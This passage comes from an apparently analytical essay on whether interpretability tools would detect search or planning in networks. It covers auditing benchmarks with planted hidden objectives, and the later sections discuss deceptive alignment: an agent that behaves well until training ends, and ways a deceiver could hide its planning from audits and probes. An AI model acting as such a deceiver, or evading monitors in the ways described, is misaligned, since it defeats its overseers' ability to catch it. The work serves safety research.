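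The account of the Sokoban network is also simpler than what Taufeeque and colleagues found. They call it a partial explanation. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and their clearest pictures of the kernels are averages over many kernels. Individual kernels often add a square or two or shift the pattern. However, predictions based on the simpler account held. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the strength of the path-extending kernels by 1.4. They also found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starts.

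### Existence and frequency

Selected cases are enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Belrose and Pope expected deep networks to have trouble with chains of if-then reasoning. Leela is a residual network, the kind they described, and its later layers use information about a move two turns away to choose the current one. The Sokoban network extends, prunes and compares paths, although its training rewarded only good play. Ordinary training can therefore produce such mechanisms, and interpretability methods can find them when researchers know roughly what to look for.

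None of these studies estimates how common the mechanisms are, even within chess. To estimate this, researchers would have to run the same tests on positions drawn at random from ordinary games and include the moves that Leela gets wrong. The couplet experiments found look-ahead in some language models and little in others. The corresponding sample for language models would be ordinary text, but no one has a test for search that could run on ordinary text without researchers first choosing the passages.

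## Testing whether the tools would find search if it were there

If researchers examine a network and report no search, we need to know their method's sensitivity, which is how often it gives a positive result for networks that do search. We also need its false-positive rate, which is how often it gives a positive result for networks that don't, because a method that always gives a positive result has a sensitivity of 100% and is useless. Suppose a team tests its method on 20 networks that search and 20 that run on heuristics, and gets positive results for 12 of the first group and 2 of the second. The method's sensitivity is 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

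Researchers can measure these rates only on networks whose mechanism they already know. They cannot use Leela, because whether it searches is an open question. They therefore build test networks by writing a program into the weights, training a network to follow a given causal structure, or training a language model to have a hidden behaviour.

### Programs written into weights

*Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues, describes a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a test of a method on four such programs, which reverse a list, sort a list, sort a list by how often each item occurs, and compute the share of earlier tokens that match a given one. The method had to pick out the parts of attention heads that belong to the program's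 circuit. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random part of the circuit above a random part outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The method scored 1.0 on all four.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural-looking networks, each to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head. During training they patched components with activations from other inputs and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would. In an older version of this training, components with no assigned step could still affect the answer, so they added a penalty for that. *InterpBench* now has 86 networks, including one with a simplified version of the Mary-and-John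 circuit.

They compared five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth. The effect size against Subnetwork Probing, one of the other methods, implies that a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand could not establish which of these two methods was better, which is a good argument for using known circuits. However, the ranking may not hold for other circuits. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, patching connections one at a time did worse than random on a model with a known circuit.

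The networks are very small and each runs one algorithm. Their training also left them with tiny gradients, which may have handicapped gradient-based methods. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that any method that fails it will not give faithful results on large language models. Passing does not guarantee faithful results on those models.

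Even a perfect score only locates the circuit, and researchers could still mistake the parts of a search for separate heuristics.

### The missing test

No published test appears to have planted a search procedure in a network and counted how often researchers found it with interpretability tools.

Garriga-Alonso comes nearest to this test in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk about work in progress. He had built toy networks with rewards embedded in them to see whether probes could recover those rewards. He says it was "very easy to find how they did the planning", but he gives no success rate and came to think the toys were unrealistic. He then turned to Sokoban, where nobody had planted the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues reported no search in their first analysis of a Sokoban network, but they missed it if the network's competing routes count as search.

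Researchers can also train a network on a task that demands search and then check whether they can recover the method. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that small transformers learned to find connections in a graph when given the right training data, and that a new interpretability technique revealed how. For each point in the graph, the network stores the set of points that can be reached from it. It merges these sets from layer to layer, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with depth. This account explains almost all of the examples, though the network may also use other heuristics on some of them.

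That is a success for reverse engineering, but it involves a looser notion of search, because the network works out what is reachable without comparing candidate plans by a criterion. The researchers also developed their technique for this problem, so the result shows that such a recovery is possible, but not how often a standard tool would succeed.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran something closer to a sensitivity test, although it tested AI research agents. They gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They then scored the answers against 11 findings drawn from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their own system, Station, recovered 76% of them on average. Rival systems with matched experiment time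 recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on.

Station's agents did best at reading planned moves from the activations and worse at changing the plan by intervention. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends at once. Du and Chung attribute part of the shortfall to the streetlight effect.

The 76% does not measure sensitivity to search. The question already suggested planning, and every copy of the test used a network that plans, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The 2025 paper describes its evidence as only "suggestive" of search. The agents run on 2026 language models, whose training data may have included that paper. Still, the spread from 6% to 76% on one network suggests that sensitivity depends on the investigator as much as on the tool.

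Researchers already have what they need for a proper test. They could write a program for a tiny game that lists the legal moves, predicts a reply to each, scores the results and picks the best move. They could then train one network to follow that program, using Gupta and colleagues' method, and a second to make the same moves with heuristics. Analysts would examine many such pairs without knowing which network was trained to search. The test would have to include several forms of search, because an interpretability method may detect one form and miss another.

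### Auditing models with hidden objectives

In tests on large language models, researchers plant a behaviour or an aim but do not specify how the model carries it out. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first well-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders.

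With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. People also cannot play the game twice, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays it repeatedly. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. The developers had used the same game to improve the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on a new model.

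AuditBench extends the test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

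| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

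The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped with individual behaviours. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without one.

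An investigator can also have relevant evidence and still miss the fault. Features for competitive programming problems were active in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agents that saw them asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, often produced false confessions, which led the agents to investigate faults the models did not have.

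All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so it gives no false-positive rate for clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two clean ones. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither clean model. With only two clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 84%. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and the audit did not rely on interpretability alone.

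Auditors in all these tests succeed by naming the behaviour. An auditor who named a model's preference for Russia's interests would score the same whether the model followed many small rules or compared possible answers. The success rates therefore show how often auditors find hidden aims, but not how often their tools would detect search.

### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow finetuning, which is extra training on data about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this marks a model even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after finetuning and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

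δ = average of (activation after finetuning − activation before).

Adding a multiple of δ to the finetuned model's activations made it write text resembling its finetuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote something about cake.

An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without it, which could ask the models 50 questions, did so for 39%. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. Because the finetuning texts all share a subject, a model can lower its training error by representing that subject all the time. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

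In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers make such a model affects how easy it is to detect. They planted three harmless quirks: false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made 61 models from two small base models, using seven training methods. Six methods added finetuning on example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh included the quirk in the data for the model's original post-training.

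They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but detectability still varied widely. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the seventh method gave some of the lowest success rates for every quirk. The ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's success twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

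Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models, each of which learned a quirk only from another model's answers. The oracle's success rate fell from 41.1% for the original models to 16.3% for these students. For students of teachers trained on pairs of answers, it was 5.6%. One possible reason is that the students saw only answers in the teacher's ordinary style, not the unnatural finetuning data. Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal in these experiments that the researchers left them out of the main results.

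Both studies suggest that tests on planted behaviours overstate how well the tools would work on a mechanism that arises in ordinary training. Such a mechanism would develop over a long period from varied data and may not leave a uniform trace. The best results also depended on comparing a model with an earlier version without the quirk, and no such version exists for a mechanism that develops during the main training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

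Tests with planted quirks probably overstate how well the tools would find search, but they may not. A planted quirk appears only in a narrow context, while a network might use search on a large share of its inputs. Researchers would then have more chances to notice it. Simple classifiers could read the Sokoban network's plans, even though nobody had planted them. The quirks in the 2026 study were also simple, and the models had about a billion parameters.

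### How far researchers trust the tools

Some of the people who developed these tools now claim less for them. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user request than a linear classifier on the raw activations. The team then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from full reverse engineering to specific safety problems, and that they judge a method by whether it helps on a measurable task.

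The same month, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the older aim of fully understanding networks is still worthwhile. He also argued that the field is finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in models trained to have mostly zero weights.

The AuditBench results support Nanda's side on practical grounds, since the agents did best with tools that don't use the model's internals. But a tool can be very good at revealing what a model will do without showing whether the model searches. The Sokoban network supports Gao on that question, because finding the competing routes took a detailed reading of the weights. Nobody has done the same for a language model thousands of times larger.

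## How much a failure to find search shows

Nobody has measured how often interpretability tools detect search, but we can still calculate what a failure to find it would mean at any sensitivity we care to assume. Suppose researchers examine a network and report no search. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of that report on the odds that the network searches:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate).

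The odds are the probability of search divided by the probability of no search, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. The top of the fraction is the chance of finding nothing in a network that searches, and the bottom is the chance of finding nothing in a network that doesn't. With a starting probability of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Odds multiplied by | Probability of search afterwards |
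|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.4% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. At 5% sensitivity, the method gives a positive result equally often in networks that search and networks that don't, so finding nothing is no evidence either way. At 10%, it is very weak evidence. Two teams that found no search would write the same sentence in their papers, but a team using a method with 90% sensitivity could reasonably conclude that the network probably doesn't search, while a team using one with 10% sensitivity would have learned almost nothing.

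### Ten studies instead of one

Weak results can add up if they are independent. With a sensitivity of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, ten independent studies would all find nothing 35% of the time in a network that searches (0.9¹⁰) and 60% of the time in one that doesn't (0.95¹⁰). Ten failures therefore multiply the odds of search by 0.58, which lowers its probability from 30% to 20%.

The ten studies add much less evidence if they would all miss search for the same reason. If ten teams apply the same tool to the same network with similar prompts, and so all get the same result, anyone who has seen one result can predict the other nine, and the probability stays at 29%.

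In a less extreme case, the tool cannot detect the kind of search that 80% of searching networks use but finds other kinds half the time, so its sensitivity is again 10%. If the teams also share their false positives, the probability never falls below about 27%, no matter how many studies they add.

Interpretability studies share blind spots. Most circuits describe a single forward pass, and attribution graphs hold attention fixed. Researchers who ask whether a network searches also usually test something narrower, such as whether a linear classifier can read candidate moves from its activations. A chess network might search over threats it has to meet instead of moves, and every study that used this kind of classifier would then miss the search.

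### The net and the fish

The astronomer Arthur Eddington told a story, reproduced in a University of St Andrews collection of quotations, about a scientist who studies fish and ignores the limits of his net. The scientist examines his catch from the sea and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that the net cannot catch, he replies, "what my net can't catch isn't fish".

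In Eddington's story, the net stands for the senses and ideas with which physicists gather knowledge. He held that physical science covers only what can be observed. That argument doesn't support the claim that networks don't search, because today's tools don't detect everything that could be observed. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues reported no search in a Sokoban network, then found competing routes in it a year later.

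A catch from a net that lets small fish through can't show that the sea has no small fish. Likewise, if a tool misses search, we have reason to doubt the claim that a network uses only the heuristics the tool finds, but no reason to doubt that those heuristics are there.

The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses the fishing example by comparing two hypotheses, that all the fish in a lake are long and that only half are. He applies the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If the net cannot hold short fish and will fill up in either case, every fish in it is certain to be long under both hypotheses. The catch therefore favours neither, however many fish it contains.

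Sober also examines the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, which, taken literally, is wrong whenever a positive finding would have counted as evidence. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would support their common ancestry, failing to find one must count at least slightly against it. But the effect may be tiny, because few organisms leave a fossil that anyone finds.

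The chance of finding an intermediate also depends on how many such organisms lived. Similarly, the chance of detecting search probably depends on how much a network searches. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that networks acquire search-like abilities gradually, so researchers should not expect a clear warning sign when a network begins to search. If so, a method might detect 90% of networks that compare long plans on most inputs but only 10% of those that occasionally compare two short ones. Finding nothing would then be good evidence against extensive search but poor evidence against modest search.

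### A limit on how often a network searches

Researchers might instead want to know how often a network searches. Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has caused no serious complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that if none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. This works because an event with a probability of 3/n would not occur in n independent cases only about 5% of the time.

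Suppose researchers draw 300 prompts at random from everything that people send to a model, and a perfect tool finds search on none of them. They could then say with 95% confidence that the model searches on at most 1% of such prompts. If the tool detects only a share s of the prompts on which the model searches, the limit becomes

3 / (n × s).

With 300 prompts, the limit is 2% at 50% sensitivity, 10% at 10% sensitivity, and 100%, or no limit, at 1% sensitivity.

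Analysing such a sample of 300 attribution graphs would take a person about 900 hours, at three hours per prompt. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the same were true of prompts on which a model searches, 900 hours of analysis would establish a limit of 4%.

Hand-picked prompts don't give such a limit for ordinary prompts. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. If researchers analyse 300 versions of the sentence about Mary and John, they can put an upper limit on how often the model searches on sentences of that form. But the model might never search on those sentences and still search on 20% of ordinary prompts. In that case, the researchers would find no search even if they analysed 30,000 versions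 instead of 300.

### Four conclusions from the same study

If a team explains a behaviour with heuristics and finds no search, readers might draw any of four conclusions. Each is stronger than the one before and needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | Extra premise | How the premise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| This behaviour, on these prompts, needs no search | The heuristics are enough on each prompt, not just on average | The circuit fails on a few difficult prompts |
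| This model does not search on these prompts | The team would have noticed a search running alongside the heuristics | The search is a backup, or later layers override its result |
| This model contains no search | The account covers every input on which the model might search | The model searches only on rare problems |
| Larger or differently trained models will contain no search | Neither size nor training adds search | Larger models can afford to plan, or training rewards them for it |

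The best circuit studies come close to justifying the claim that a behaviour needs no search. For example, the heuristic and trigonometric accounts of two-digit addition both describe a method without search. Researchers still need to check the prompts on which the circuit does badly.

Showing that the model runs no search on the same prompts requires different evidence, because a network can do unnecessary work. Leela often looks ahead to the winning move and then plays a different one. An analysis of what determined the final move could miss the look-ahead because it had so little effect on the result.

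No sample of prompts can show that a model contains no search. Even a perfect tool and a random sample would only put an upper bound on how often the model searches on inputs like those in the sample. To rule search out, researchers would have to understand the weights well enough to know what the network does on any input. They have come close to this in tiny networks that do modular addition, but not in any language model.

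Drawing conclusions about larger or differently trained models from the models studied depends on a theory of what training produces. For example, even a complete account of the smallest Qwen-3 model would not have shown that the largest one tested plans its choice between "a" and "an".

The argument from heuristics to safety needs this last and strongest conclusion, because the networks people worry about are more capable than the ones researchers have reverse-engineered. Most of the evidence covers specific behaviours on specific prompts, so the argument depends mainly on premises that circuit studies do not test.

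### When heuristics explain everything

The calculations so far treat a study as if its only result were a failure to find search. But researchers usually find something else instead, and that finding can matter more than the failure. Sober points out that we should use the more specific observation in such cases. In his example, "we found no intermediate fossil" leaves out that we found fossils of other kinds, which may or may not favour separate ancestry.

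Finding a few heuristics in a network is weak evidence that it doesn't search, because networks that search use heuristics too. Suppose researchers would find some heuristics in 95% of networks without search and in 90% of networks with it. If the probability of search was 30% beforehand, finding some would lower it to 29%.

A complete account of a network's behavior in terms of heuristics is much stronger evidence against search. Suppose researchers could produce one for 40% of networks without search, and would mistakenly think they had one for only 2% of networks with it. An apparently complete account would then lower the probability of search from 30% to about 2%. Such accounts are rare, but that matters little because the result depends on the ratio of the two rates.

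A complete account of a network's heuristics would have to hold on new prompts where a simple rule and a search would give different answers, explain every backup mechanism, and show how the heuristics work together. McCracken and colleagues come closest with their account of modular addition in networks without attention. The accounts of OthelloGPT and of arithmetic in language models are less complete.

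Comparing plans would not help with any of these tasks, so we knew before the studies that search was unlikely. We would learn more from a complete account of a task where planning helps.

### Whether hidden search is an excuse

Someone who believes that networks are shallow might object that, by this reasoning, no evidence could count against hidden search. When researchers explain a circuit, a believer in hidden search can say that the search happens in the reconstruction error. If a better dictionary reduces that error, the believer can say that the search happens in the attention patterns or on prompts that nobody has tried. Some part of a large network will always be unexplained, so the believer can always give a reply of this kind.

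The objection applies to people who treat the unexplained part as evidence for search, which the likelihood calculation doesn't support. If a study with a sensitivity of 10% fails to find search, someone who thought search was 80% likely should lower that to 79%, and someone who thought it was 2% likely should lower that to 1.9%. The changes are small because the tools are weak, but both are reductions, so neither person should claim that the study confirmed their view.

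Failing to find one form of search should also lower the total probability of search, even if the network might use another form. Suppose someone gives a probability of 15% to search over moves and 15% to some other form, such as search over threats. A new tool detects search over moves 90% of the time when it is present and has a false-positive rate of 5% on every other network, including those that use the other form. If the tool finds nothing, the probability of search over moves falls to about 2%, while the probability of the other form rises only to about 17%. The other form remains possible, but the total probability of search has fallen from 30% to about 19%.

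People on either side can also avoid the problem by stating in advance what would change their minds. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* does this for the view that networks use messy heuristics. It predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) will not learn either of the two textbook algorithms. It also predicts that GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one search algorithm could handle both games. A reader of the essay expected that a network with enough layers would learn one of the knapsack algorithms. Researchers could settle that disagreement by experiment.

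People who believe that models do hidden search should be equally specific. They could name a kind of problem on which a model should search, predict which change to a rejected option would alter the model's choice, and say how large the effect should be. If a method that reliably detects planted search then found nothing, they would have to substantially lower their probability that the model searches on such problems.

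Sceptics can make their view just as hard to refute. If they redescribe every search that is found as "sophisticated pattern matching", no experiment on Leela could show that they are wrong. They too need to say which result would count as search.

While interpretability tools remain weak, people disagree mostly because they start with different probabilities that a network uses search, so they have to argue for those probabilities directly. They can do so with theoretical arguments about whether training favours a compact search procedure or a collection of rules that take less computation. People can assess these arguments without any interpretability evidence, and a weak negative result can't replace them.

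### Deceptive alignment

The argument that networks are safe because they rely on heuristics concerns deceptive networks, which are harder to find than ordinary networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The trainers reward it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two runs.

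If the agent goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood the situation would therefore behave perfectly until training ended.

The behaviour that people fear would not appear on any prompt collected during training, and it may also be rare afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would occur thousands of times a day, but a sample of 300 queries would have only a 0.03% chance of including it. To show that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million random queries with no cases. Analysing the circuits for that many queries,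 at three hours each, would take one person about 4,500 years of full-time work.

Some methods estimate more efficiently how often a model produces a rare output. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each query to measure its probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small set to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

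*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's activations to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model misbehaves. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would require about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

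These methods help with rare behaviour on familiar kinds of input, but deceptive alignment involves a change in the inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. A deceiver like the one on the grid would behave differently because a change in its inputs indicated that training was over. Wu and Hilton (2024) cite this kind of shift as a reason to study rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, since it can make the worst behaviour much more likely. But their methods, which they tested on small transformers, require researchers to specify the input distribution in advance.

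A failure to find search could still be informative, because a deceiver might search long before it misbehaves. On the grid, the agent has to work out during training that going to A now will let it reach B later. A sufficiently sensitive tool could detect that planning while the agent's behaviour was still perfect. This is an advantage of looking inside a network over only testing its behaviour.

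Two things could remove the advantage. Hubinger and colleagues expect that once a deceptive network cooperates fully with training, its own objective will be largely irrelevant to its outputs. Experiments that measure effects on the output might then find nothing, because the network's planning and an honest rule would produce the same answer. The network could also store the result of its planning as a simple rule, such as "do what the trainers reward unless there are signs that training is over". It would then use only heuristics on the sampled prompts and begin to search when those signs appeared.

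Suppose that 30% of models search, that 1% of those are deceivers, and that a model can't be a deceiver without searching. The probability that a given model is a deceiver is then 0.3%. Suppose also that search is as easy to detect in deceivers as in other models that search. If a method that detects 90% of models that search finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04%. If the method detects only 10% of them, the probability falls to 0.28%.

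But if deceivers search only on inputs outside the sample, the 90% method is no more likely to flag a deceiver than a model without search. Finding nothing would then slightly raise the probability of a deceiver, to 0.4%, because the result counts against harmless models that search but not against deceivers. The method's sensitivity to search in general therefore matters less than its sensitivity to a deceiver's search on the prompts researchers have.

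A model might also plan a deception in its written text instead of within a forward pass. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that current models that deceive strategically mostly state their intent in writing, and struggle to take complex actions when they don't. For these models, reading the text is a better test for such plans than a circuit analysis of one token, but it would stop being a good test if later models could do the same planning without writing it down.

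Finding search would not show deception either. In the example above, a method that proved beyond doubt that a model searches would raise the probability of a deceiver from 0.3% to 1%. The Sokoban network compares routes for its boxes, and nobody suspects it of deceiving its trainers. According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires three further things:

- The network has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
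- It has some model of the objective it is being selected for.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

A network can compare chess moves without meeting any of these conditions. Deception in the ordinary sense also requires intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites a standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Even a search that predicts how people will react to an answer could be used to explain something clearly.

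Researchers have tried to detect deception more directly, but the signals they use produce both false positives and false negatives. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for misalignment in AI models, reports tests of existing deception probes on harmless prompts. These prompts asked the model to be sarcastic, to give only wrong answers, or to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often gave positive results even though the model was not trying to mislead anyone.

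*The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined sparse dictionary features while a model lied in a game. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the examples, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The labels came from an automatic procedure, so some of them may be wrong. Someone who took the inactive features as evidence of honesty would have been mistaken, since the transcript plainly showed the model lying.
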